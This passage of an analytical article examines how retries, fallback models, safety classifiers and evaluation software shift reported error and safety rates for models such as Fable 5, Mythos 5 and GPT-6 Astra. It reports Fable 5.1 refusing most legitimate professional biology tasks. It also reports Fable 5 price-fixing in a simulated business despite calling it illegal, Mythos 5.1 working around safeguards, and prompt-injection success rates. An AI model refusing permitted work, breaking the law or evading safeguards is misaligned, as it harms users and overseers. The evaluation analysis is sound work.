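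Artificial Analysis also appears to have changed its index, since it first listed Fable 5 at 64.9 and then at 62 in September, so Fable 5.1's score of 66 is best compared with the 62.

The later model, Fable 5.1, still declined many professional biology tasks. LatchBio, which builds benchmarks for biological data analysis, ran it on 10,552 task attempts and found refusals on all of its longest tasks. On one drug development benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that it could hardly compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 quantitatively, because the few tasks Fable completed were not of typical difficulty.

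Outside the biosecurity tests, most of these refusals came after Fable had begun its analysis, typically after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. LatchBio suggests that the model had opened the data by then, which may have set off the classifier. A refusal at that stage discards work that may be correct, whereas a request blocked at the start has not produced any. LatchBio recommends switching on a fallback model so that users don't lose their progress.

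The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. On the same tasks from a spatial biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, and outside the biosecurity tests Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi.

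## Safety results for one model with and without its filters

The classifiers on Fable 5 affect its safety results as well as its benchmark scores. If a classifier stops a harmful answer, the answer doesn't count as a failure in a test of the finished product, even if the model would have caused harm without the classifier. With most products, outsiders can't separate the model's behavior from the effect of its filters. Here they can compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, which has the same model weights but fewer of these filters, because Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes safety results for both. Anthropic mostly tested Mythos 5 without any filters.

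### Which version took which test

Anthropic chose the version to suit the purpose of each test:

| Tests | Version tested | Flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Mythos 5 and an earlier "helpful-only" version | No filters |
| Cybersecurity skills | Mythos 5 | No filters |
| Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, elections | Both | Classifiers and fallback on for Fable 5, number of flags not given |
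| Malicious use of agents, prompt injection | Mostly Mythos 5 | No filters, except in some prompt-injection tests |
| Main alignment audit | Mythos 5 | No filters |
| Smaller audit of misuse | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 takes over, and its behavior counts |

The helpful-only version lacks the training that teaches Claude to refuse harmful requests. Biosecurity experts used it to find out what the model can do, including tasks the released version might refuse.

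In the tests of harmful requests, Anthropic measured the share of responses that did not assist the harm. A refusal by Fable 5, a block by a classifier and a safe answer from Opus 4.8 would presumably all count as successes. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the agent tests because its classifiers might act on a request before it reached the model, and the score would then reflect both the classifiers and the model's own response.

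### Where the filters made a difference

On ordinary safety tests, the filters made almost none:

| Share of acceptable responses | Mythos 5, no filters | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | 97.09% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Long conversations on child safety | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm | 54% | 58% | 96% |

The first two columns differ by less than the margin of error in every row, as expected, since the classifiers that set Fable 5 apart cover topics such as biology and cybersecurity. The improvement in the last column comes with the app's system prompt, the instructions Anthropic gives the model there. Failures in the self-harm conversations fell from 42% to 4% with this prompt. The sample was small, about 50 conversations judging by the margins of error, but the drop is too large to be chance. A developer who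 uses the API without similar instructions should not rely on the 96% success rate.

The filters greatly change the cybersecurity results. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a fully working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, but says the classifiers fire so consistently on these tests that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, its fallback model.

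The evidence for this is good but indirect. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward a working exploit, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. But the flags came after 27 turns on average, and Fable 5 did the work until then. Only a score measured with the fallback on would show whether that earlier work helps Opus.

Filters can also reverse a ranking. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that an AI agent will follow them. Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser scenarios with up to ten attacks each, with and without the safeguards it had designed for this purpose:

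| Attacks that succeeded | No safeguards | Safeguards in use in June | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, with extended thinking | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally vulnerable. With the June safeguards, attacks succeeded 13 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 4.8, because the safeguards stopped only 78% of the attacks that would have worked on Mythos 5, compared with 98% on Opus 4.8. A catch rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to how well similar safeguards will protect another.

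The alignment audits, in which one AI model probes another in simulated scenarios, show the effect of the filters less clearly. Mythos 5 without filters was about as willing to assist misuse as Opus 4.8. In the smaller audit, where every model had its production filters, Fable 5 was less willing than Opus 4.8. The two audits used different scenarios, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the filters alone. Requests to Fable 5 also fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the transcripts.

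Fallback made several safety scores slightly worse when Anthropic audited the successor, Fable 5.1, with all its filters on, because the fallback models were less well aligned than Fable 5.1. The fallback models were also less capable of giving dangerous help, so the filters probably reduced the harm that bad behavior could do, even though they slightly increased its recorded rate.

### Exposure and tendency

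Tests with filters estimate exposure, which is how often users of a particular product encounter harmful output. Exposure depends on the model, the filters, the system prompt and what people ask. Tests without filters measure the model's tendency, which is how it behaves when nothing outside it intervenes.

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 and concludes that Fable 5's will be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for tasks that don't trigger the classifiers, but much weaker for attempted misuse, where Opus 4.8 often takes over.

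*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* objects that testing without filters scores a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. The article is about capability, but the objection applies equally to safety. A company deciding whether to let employees use a browser agent should care about the 6.5% in the table above, because the 29.7% is for a product that nobody offers.

Still, there are several situations in which the unfiltered result matters as well.

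Some people use the model with fewer filters. Anthropic gives vetted organizations access to Mythos models. Its code vulnerability scanner, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all its enterprise customers. Anthropic also runs its own cybersecurity tests with the safeguards off. In September, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low". The June estimate was "very low", although it appeared as "low" in the summary of the June card until Anthropic corrected it.

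Anyone who stole Mythos 5's weights could also run the model without its filters. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unfiltered biological capabilities, by this or other means.

Filters also change. Anthropic narrowed the biology block in August, and Fable 5.1 then allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had blocked. Each change lets more of the model's own answers through, so measurements of exposure from June go out of date. The unfiltered results for Fable 5 remain valid as long as its weights stay the same.

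Finally, filters that screen for dangerous topics do not catch misconduct in ordinary work. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had Fable 5 run vending machines in competition with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 started price-fixing, and it described the practice as illegal before going ahead. No request triggered the fallback, so this test of the public product also tested the unfiltered model. A developer who uses Fable 5 as a purchasing agent is exposed to the same tendency.

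### What a clean record says about rare failures

On 300 harmful requests about elections, Mythos 5 had no failures without filters, and Fable 5 apparently had two with them. The filters are unlikely to have caused the two failures, because a model that fails on 1% of such requests would still have no failures in 300 about 5% of the time.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit whenever evaluators find no harmful answers. Suppose they read 3,000 answers delivered by a filtered system and none are harmful. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3000. The chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful delivered answers. In general, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of answers read.

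The limit for the model's first attempts is higher. If the filter catches 90% of harmful attempts, only a tenth of them reach the evaluators:

upper limit on harmful first attempts = 0.1% / (1 − 0.9) = 1%

At that rate, the model would produce about 30 harmful first attempts in 3,000 requests, and the filter would catch all of them roughly one time in 20. The calculation assumes that the filter rarely discards harmless answers. If it discarded half of them, 3,000 delivered answers would represent about 6,000 requests, and the limit would be 0.5%.

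The result depends heavily on the catch rate. The 78% and 98% below are the rates from the browser test, used here only as examples:

| Harmful attempts that the filter catches | Upper limit on harmful first attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 78% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 98% | 5% |

The better the filter, the less an evaluator can learn about the underlying model from a clean record. Reading the flagged answers too would solve this. If the model produced harmful answers 1% of the time, about 27 of them would be among the flagged answers, so an evaluator who finds none there either can lower the upper limit on the model's rate of harmful answers to 0.1%. But this works only if the model has written an answer, and Fable 5's classifiers often intervene before it has.

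The answers in a real test are rarely independent. With the updated browser safeguards, none of the 1,290 attacks on Mythos 5, spread across 129 scenarios, succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.23%. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks succeeded. Had those attacks been independent, about 97% of scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 55% did, so attacks on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of 2.3%, which is safer to quote. Even that may be too low for future attacks, because Anthropic developed the new safeguards in response to poor results on this test.

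Some failures are too rare for a test of this size to detect reliably. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safeguards to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 3,000 completions would contain no such case 74% of the time.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without "system-level safeguards", such as filters, to check that the model's underlying behavior was good enough. It also ran its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, without these safeguards. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes three layers of protection: refusals the model learns in training, classifiers around the model, and offline detection of abuse. The jailbreak tests measure only the learned refusals.

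OpenAI made an exception for users under 18, testing the model with the protections for that age group in place. For difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tested Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI's system card, like Anthropic's, therefore includes results both with and without safeguards, and readers have to check which kind each result is.

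OpenAI's error rates are also a poor estimate of exposure because the company built the main tests from cases that its existing models were handling badly. It warns that the rates do not represent ordinary traffic. They are useful for comparing Astra with its predecessor, but multiplying them by the number of ChatGPT users would produce a meaningless total.

In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. A regenerating system, by contrast, needs only one acceptable answer and discards the failures. Failing a model for a single unsafe answer is right when an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, did something similar with prompt injections against Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that the attacker's chance of success rose from 0.1% with one attempt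 to 4.8% with 100.

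## Evaluation software that reruns or drops failed samples

Regeneration can also happen inside the software that runs an evaluation. Test runs fail for many mundane reasons, such as a server timeout or a bug in the agent's code. The software then either reruns the question or leaves it out of the score. Either choice can be reasonable, but both discard an attempt, and evaluators seldom publish how often this happened.

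Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) read the code of 50 popular evaluation and training repositories for *Rollout Cards*. None of the repositories reported failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score, and 31 dropped failures without showing how many. Codebases also handle the same fault differently. When a judge model's reply contains no readable rating, the code for the chatbot test MT-Bench leaves that answer out of the average, while OpenAI's Evals library can give it the lowest possible score.

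### How Inspect handles a crash

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, is one of the better cases in that audit because it logs failures. In Inspect, a sample is one test question. By default, Inspect stops the evaluation at the first error, which is safe but impractical for a long run. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes two options that relax this default. With `fail_on_error`, the evaluator sets how many errors to tolerate, for example 10% of samples. With `retry_on_error`, Inspect reruns a crashed sample up to a chosen number of times. It keeps the earlier errors in the `error_retries` field and scores only the last attempt.

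UK AISI warns that these retries can distort the results. If only certain kinds of input trigger a bug in the agent, the agent gets more tries at those inputs than at others and may succeed on them more often as a result.

Suppose that on one kind of question an agent answers correctly 50% of the time, answers wrongly 20% of the time, and crashes the other 30%, always after taking a wrong turn. Counting crashes as failures gives an accuracy of 50%, while rerunning each crashed attempt until the agent finishes gives 50/70, or 71.4%. With reruns, the bug acts as an accidental checker that catches 60% of wrong attempts and raises no false alarms. With retries off, Inspect normally leaves failed samples unscored, so accuracy on the remaining samples is still 71.4%.

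UK AISI recommends checking afterwards whether the results of retried samples differ significantly from the rest. This would reveal a bug that mostly affects unusually easy or hard questions. But it would miss the bias in the example, where accuracy is 71.4% both for samples that crashed at first and for those that didn't. It also helps to count every crashed first attempt as wrong and see how far the score falls.

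UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* shows how much error handling can change reported accuracy even without retries. In its example, one of four samples is right, one is wrong, one hits an error, and one gets an unreadable verdict from the judge model. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only two samples have a score. An evaluator can switch on `score_on_error` to score whatever the agent had done before it crashed. If the third sample had crashed while the agent was working and its partial work was wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3.

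### Why restarting favours short answers

Even without a bug, long generations are more likely to be interrupted than short ones, so restarting the unfinished ones shifts the output towards shorter answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper for a family of Chinese open-weight models, warns that restarting them from scratch is "mathematically incorrect". DeepSeek's computing cluster can pause any job to make room for a more urgent one, and hardware failures are common. The warning is about text that models generate during training, but the same reasoning applies to benchmarks.

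Grabowski, in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, tested this with 100,000 texts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. His prompt let the model choose between a one-line poem, a haiku, a limerick and a novel chapter. The interruptions were simulated. They arrived at random, 31 seconds apart on average, so a request that takes t seconds fails with probability

1 − e^(−t/31)

A haiku took 2.38 seconds on average, which gives a failure rate of 7.4%. A novel chapter took 11.52 seconds, which gives 31.0%. About 10% of all requests failed, and Grabowski simulated retries until every request succeeded:

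| | No interruptions | Interruptions and retries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 73.5 | 59.4 | −19.2% |
| Novel chapters | 11,499 | 8,919 | −22.4% |
| Texts of at least 600 words | 2,904 | 1,961 | −32.5% |

A rough calculation gives nearly the same number of chapters. Chapters made up 11.5% of the original texts, and about 69% of them would finish without an interruption, compared with 90% of all texts, so their share after retries should be about 11.5% × 69/90 = 8.8%.

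The effect is probably smaller on most benchmarks. Grabowski used a single prompt whose answers ranged from a few words to over a thousand. On a benchmark, a retry produces another answer to the same question, so the bias depends on how much the answers to each question vary in length.

Restarting long generations could move a score in either direction. Grabowski points out that a long generation may be stuck in a reasoning loop, in which case a restart gives the model a second chance. But if a model needs long reasoning to solve a hard problem, restarts will favour its shorter and less successful attempts.

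A retry does not bias the error rate when the failure is independent of the output, for example when a server refuses the connection before the model has written anything. Such a fault removes right and wrong attempts at the same rate, so the multiplier in the odds formula given at the start is 1.

DeepSeek's software saves each token as the model generates it and, after an interruption, continues from the saved text. This avoids the bias because the interruption delays the answer but doesn't change which answer the model gives. Restarting with the same random seed also works if the system is fully deterministic, though it repeats work already done. Outside evaluators often can't do either because they don't control the software that runs the model.

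### What a score can hide when questions are missing

Some tools combine dropping with retrying. In a guide to LangSmith, its evaluation platform, LangChain suggests ignoring errors on the first pass, so that the software doesn't log the failed runs. The evaluator then reruns the failed examples and adds the results to the same experiment. Unless the evaluator keeps a separate record, the finished experiment won't show which examples failed at first. An evaluator who skips the second pass gets an average over only the examples that ran without errors.

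Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, caught this problem in his own data. He was comparing reasoning methods on small open models, and one method asked the model to choose the best of eight solutions, all placed in a single prompt. When the solutions were long, the prompt exceeded the server's limit and the request failed. For the smallest model, only 78 of 150 questions from MATH-500 survived. Harder problems have longer solutions, so the survivors were much easier than the full set:

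| Accuracy | 78 surviving questions | 72 missing questions | All 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.9% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| Best of eight, chosen by the model | 75.6% | 38.9% | 58.0% |

The middle column follows from the other two. Mirzaei solved the problem by quadrupling the per-request limit that had caused the failures, then rerunning only the missing questions. Because he raised the limit first, the rerun removed a bias instead of adding one.

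Excluding a fixed list of tasks in advance is less risky, since the same tasks are missing for every model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, in some cases because their tests need network access. Epoch calculated that leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the bash-only leaderboard by 0.1 points. Models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier bash-only run, so not all of the excluded tasks were impossible.

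OpenAI reported its scores on a subset of 477 tasks. Anthropic pointed this out in May 2025 when it compared OpenAI's models with Claude 4, which it had tested on all 500. OpenAI's o3 had scored 69.1%. As with Fable 5.1's diverted tasks, the missing 23 leave only a range for the full set:

- if o3 failed all 23: 0.691 × 477 / 500 = 65.9%
- if o3 solved all 23: (0.691 × 477 + 23) / 500 = 70.5%

Both Claude 4 models scored above 72% in a single attempt, so the missing tasks can't explain their lead over o3. A lead of less than 1.4 points would have been open to doubt.

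The same calculation works for any score with missing questions, and needs no assumption about why they are missing:

| Result | Questions counted | Score on those | Possible range for all | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on SWE-bench Verified | 477 of 500 | 69.1% | 65.9% to 70.5% | unknown |
| GPT-5 Mini on Epoch's task list | 484 of 500 | 59.8% | 57.9% to 61.1% | 59.9% |
| Mirzaei's smallest model, one attempt | 78 of 150 | 67.9% | 35.3% to 83.3% | 47.3% |

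The width of the range equals the share of missing questions. The score is still informative if 3% or 5% are missing, but if half are missing, it gives very little information unless the evaluator can show that the failures were random.

### Deciding which failures belong to the model

Counting every broken run as a model failure would also be an error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that up to 6% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 failed because of faults in the company's computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. That is more than the gap between many leading models' scores. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues excluded about 27% of Terminal-Bench trials as infrastructure failures, which they would otherwise have blamed on the agents.

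However, the model partly causes some faults. Anthropic's cluster initially shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its specified memory. Allowing three times the specified resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% without significantly changing the success rate, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost four points, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory.

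One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models install large data science packages and run out of memory before they write any solution code. Others write the mathematics themselves and stay within the memory limit. If the evaluator reran crashed attempts until a model happened to choose the method that needs less memory, the score would hide a weakness.

A workable rule is to rerun an attempt only if the fault was equally likely whatever the model wrote, and to score it otherwise. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, applies a simple version of this rule based on timing. It reruns an attempt if a fault occurs before the agent starts, but counts every attempt once the agent has started, so an agent can't get another try by breaking its own network connection. If the damage prevents the tests from running, the attempt scores zero.

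The timing rule is strict, because even a power cut halfway through would count against the agent. But the rule is hard to manipulate and doesn't require anyone to judge individual cases.

*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with personal files, is more lenient. It reruns an agent after a malformed output, an empty answer or a hard timeout, but never after a wrong answer. Malformed outputs and empty answers are often the model's own mistakes, so rerunning the agent after them can hide first-attempt failures, just as a format retry does.

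Applied to common faults, the rule gives roughly the following:

| Fault | Can it depend on the model's output? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable before the model starts | No | Rerun |
| Connection lost partway through | Yes, through length | Resume, or restart with the same seed |
| Judge model's server fails | Rarely | Rerun the judge only |
| Agent runs out of memory | Often | Score, provided a known correct solution fits within the limit |
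| Agent runs out of time | Yes | Score the work it left |
| Malformed or empty answer | Yes | Score as wrong |

Scoring the work left after a timeout is fairer than giving an automatic zero, since Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed the tests. Evaluators need to handle judge failures separately because Inspect's `retry_on_error` can rerun the whole sample when the judge's server fails, which also gives the model a new attempt.

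Evaluators also need a policy for faults that persist. *ThunderSync* (2026) allows reruns only for infrastructure faults, with the same task and seed, and keeps all of them in the record. If a task remains unavailable, the evaluation counts as incomplete and the task stays in the denominator. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) accepts some missing runs but reports coverage, which is scored runs divided by planned runs. Coverage in its additional experiments was 2,062 of 2,073, or 99.47%, so the missing runs could change the overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point.

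The right treatment of a failed sample also depends on what the evaluator is measuring. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows up to 30 attempts when a call to a model's API fails. Staff review any question that still fails, and the company withholds results affected by persistent faults. The company also measures how fast different providers run the models. For those tests, its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* has, since November 2026, counted a server error or timeout on the provider's side as a speed of zero. A customer choosing a provider needs to know about those failures, even though they aren't evidence of how well the model answers questions.

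## Which error rate answers which question

The six cases differ in who rejects an attempt, why, and how much of this a reader can see. The table compares one example from each.

| Case | Who regenerates | What the checker tests | Are its misses known? | What readers can see | Change in the headline failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format retries (Claude Haiku 4.5) | The developer's retry code | Written format rules | No misses on format, content unchecked | Every attempt | 100% of first attempts to 5.1% of steps |
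| Code resampled against tests (two-difficulty model of Llama 3.1 8B) | The developer's code | Behavior on a few inputs | Yes, from longer tests | Every program | 44.1% to 28.4% (0% by the short tests) |
| Filtered patches (Claude Sonnet 4) | Anthropic, before scoring | Existing features, then a scoring model's preference | No | Procedure and both scores, but not the number of attempts | 27.3% to 19.8% |
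| Fallback (Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond) | Anthropic's API, using an older model | Risky topics | The checker ignores correctness | Both scores, and the model behind each attempt | 44.4% to 6.8% |
| Safety filters (browser attacks on Mythos 5) | Nobody: the safeguards stop the attack | Prompt injection | Yes, 22% in June | Results with and without safeguards | 29.7% to 6.5% |
| Evaluation software (Mirzaei's smallest model) | The evaluator's software drops or reruns the question | Whether the request failed | The checker ignores correctness | Usually nothing, but everything here | 52.7% to 32.1% |

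The size of the change is a poor guide to its importance. Haiku's failure rate falls the most, but that rate counts only format errors. Sonnet 4's rate falls by only 7.5 points, but that is about twice its 3.6-point single-attempt lead over OpenAI's o3.

Disclosure matters more. Verma, as well as Stroebl and colleagues, released all their attempts, so outsiders can calculate the first-attempt, delivered and per-attempt rates for format retries and resampled code. But these researchers were studying failures and resampling, whereas companies that regenerate outputs as part of a product or a launch tend to publish scores without the counts behind them.

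### The system view and the model view

On one view, the delivered error rate is the true one because users meet the whole system. Anthropic expressed this view when it reported SWE-bench results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saying that the benchmark measures "an entire 'agent', rather than a model in isolation". An agent is the model plus the software that writes its prompts, runs its commands and returns the results. SWE-bench's maintainers likewise call systems that make several attempts and review them "totally valid solutions" for fixing GitHub issues.

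If the delivered output is what counts, someone has to be able to receive it. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), called the Claude 4 results "arguably misleading" because some of the scores came from a version that users could not access. He thought users would benefit from systems that select the best of several answers, but he would report scores obtained this way only if a product worked that way, as OpenAI's o1-pro did.

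The opposing view is that a score with a model's name on it must describe that model. SWE-bench's maintainers also have some sympathy with this view. They added the bash-only results because they were "initially interested in evaluating LMs primarily" when they created the benchmark. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of elementary questions, left out agent tasks so that the results "reflect the model rather than external tools or agent harnesses".

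Part of the argument is about honest labelling, but the more important part is about prediction. Discarded failures show what will happen when the checker is weak, changed or absent. Consider two systems that regenerate until the checker accepts, with equally hard requests and a false alarm rate of 5%:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt error rate | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong attempts that the checker catches | 80% | 94.8% |
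| Attempts per request | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| Delivered error rate | 2.29% | 2.29% |
| Delivered error rate if the checker catches only half | 5.5% | 18.4% |
| Delivered error rate with no checker | 10% | 30% |

Users now get the same quality from A and B, though B's users wait a little longer. After a change that weakens both checkers, B delivers more than three times as many errors as A, a difference nobody could have predicted from the delivered error rate before the change.

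The dispute depends largely on whether the checker will stay the same. A company that buys a finished product and uses it unchanged can mostly ignore the discarded attempts, but checkers sometimes change without the customer doing anything, as Fable 5's classifiers did.

The choice of error rate also depends on whether discarding an attempt undoes its effects. A rejected paragraph can simply be thrown away. But if an agent sends an email or deletes a file before the checker flags its work, a second attempt may not repair the damage, and a delivered error rate based only on the final output would not count it.

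The model view is also limited, because no score describes a model alone. Anthropic pointed out that SWE-bench results can vary significantly with the surrounding software even when the model is the same. A first-attempt error rate also depends on the prompt, tools and time limit, so it still describes a system, but a simpler one that other people can reproduce more easily.

### Matching the rate to the decision

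| Who is asking | What they need |
|---|---|
| A buyer choosing a product | Delivered error rate, exhausted requests, cost and delay |
| A developer improving a system | First-attempt error rate, divided by type of error |
| A safety assessor | Harmful first attempts, harmful delivered outputs and the checker's miss rate |
| Someone comparing models | The same rate for each model, at an equal attempt budget |

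Artificial Analysis's September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1 gave buyers much of what they need, including the share of output from fallback models and the cost per task. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the company's index at $3.76 per task. At the next setting down it scored 65 at $2.72, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Moving from Opus 5 to the lower Fable setting adds two points for $0.38 per task, and moving from there to maximum effort adds one more point for $1.04. Buyers would also want to know how many tasks ended without an answer and how long the slow ones took.

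Average delay can be as misleading as average error. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests and no cap, the average is 1.26 attempts per request, but hard requests take about three.

A buyer may also define an error differently from the benchmark. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The paper found that many AI-written patches that pass the tests would not be accepted into the projects. Some of those patches may work but still be unwelcome, for example because they are badly written. Snorkel AI (2026) therefore publishes two solve rates on its Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard, a basic one for passing behavioral tests and a "tasteful" one that takes code quality into account.

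Developers need a breakdown of errors by type because systems with similar error rates can need different repairs. In Verma's study, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed validation on 13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0% of all attempts, rates too close to rank them. But most of GPT-4o's failures were copies of the schema instead of answers, most of Sonnet 4.6's exceeded length limits, and most of GPT-4o mini's had identifiers that broke the naming rule.

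Even an error category like "broke the naming rule" can be too broad. Verma's rule was a single pattern that limited both the characters and the length of an identifier. When he loosened the character rule for two GPT-5.6 models, the number of identifiers that began with a digit, such as `888_7th_avenue`, fell from four to none, but overlong ones still occurred. These counts are tiny, but a developer who had logged only "pattern violation" might have expected the change to fix both problems.

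For a safety assessor, the miss rate connects the other two rates. If every flag ends in a refusal,

share of requests with harmful output = harmful first attempts × share of those that the filter misses

Suppose 1% of first attempts are harmful and the filter misses 2% of those. Then 0.02% of requests end in harmful output. An assessor reading delivered outputs would have to read about 15,000 without finding a harmful one to establish an upper limit that low. A few hundred harmful attempts are enough to roughly estimate the miss rate.

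As the browser tests showed, a miss rate measured on one model may not hold for another. The multiplication also assumes that people run into the filter's gaps by chance, but attackers look for them.

Models given the same number of attempts may still use different numbers of tokens. Artificial Analysis found that the highest of Fable 5.1's five effort settings used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest and raised the index score from 58 to 66. A chart that gives every model one attempt can therefore favor the model that writes the most before answering.

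Lambert lists three reasonable ways to compare models: as customers will use them, at their best, or in groups that use similar amounts of computation per question. The third is closest to an equal budget, but companies don't release the data for it, so he compares models as customers will use them and ignores the taller, shaded bars on launch charts. The right budget also depends on the use. Stroebl and colleagues note that in security-sensitive software a bug can become an exploitable vulnerability, so a wrong program may do far more harm than a correct one does good. A comparison at 100 attempts per task would then be of little use to a buyer who should stop after one or two.

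### Right once or right every time

Researchers use two similar-looking measures for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Take a model that is right 90% of the time and give it five attempts. If the attempts are independent,

pass@5 = 1 − 0.1^5 = 99.999%

pass^5 = 0.9^5 = 59%

Pass@5 is the success rate a regenerating system could achieve with a cap of five attempts and a checker that never errs. Earlier sections called this coverage. Pass^5 is the chance that all five answers are right when someone runs the model five times without a checker.

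The independence assumption strongly affects pass@k and pass^k. If a model always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the other 10%, both measures equal 90% for any k. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The gap between the two measures therefore shows how much of the error rate comes from inconsistency, which regeneration can repair, rather than inability, which it can't.

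The same arithmetic applies to a series of different requests, where it favors the system view. In the first worked example, someone who makes 20 requests a day would have an error-free day 12% of the time with first attempts alone and 63% of the time with regeneration.

Humanity's First Exam measures this kind of consistency in current models. It has 544 text and image questions that most people can answer, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. One asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the top five got these results:

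| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in a family | 100% |
| Right consistently, across repeated runs and related prompts | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

These models succeeded at least once in every family, so a perfect checker and a few retries would have hidden all their errors. They failed at least once in about one family in seven when no checker was used. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

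These figures probably overstate inconsistency on everyday questions. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on questions where models are unreliable. The figures may also be out of date, because frontier models have made significant progress on the exam in six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

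Rewording a question can expose the same problem. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of each question. On GSM8K, median accuracy was 93.8%, but the median share of questions answered correctly was 77.8% when counting only those answered correctly in every wording, and 97.8% when counting those answered correctly in at least one. The median model answered 64% of the questions it had failed in the original wording correctly in at least one other wording. A retry loop that rephrased the question could correct many of these failures if its checker could tell which answer was right.

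### Models that discard their own drafts

All of this assumes that "first attempt" has a definite meaning. Current models usually reason before they answer. They may try an approach, find a mistake, start again and show only the result, which is effectively regeneration. It is unclear why an answer that follows ten abandoned drafts should count as a first attempt when a JSON object that follows one validation error counts as a second.

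The objection matters in practice because a company could train a model to do internally what its retry loop used to do. The first-attempt error rate would fall, and users might notice no difference. Lambert calls the distinction between test-time compute (extra computation spent on producing an answer) and ordinary use of a model "very strained". He also found it hard to know what Anthropic's baseline was when it described Claude 4 scores as excluding such computation.

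A workable boundary for the first attempt is the first output passed to a checker outside the model. Everything the model writes up to that point is part of the first attempt, and anything it writes after a flag is part of a new one. This convention is useful because the output at that point is what the user would have received without a checker, which is what a first-attempt error rate should predict. The model's self-correction also remains when the model is used in another product, while a validator or filter may not.

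Internal reasoning also does not hide the errors that remain after it. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often treated a SWE-bench issue as solved when its patch later failed the hidden tests. Each of those patches counted as a failure, however many drafts came before it.

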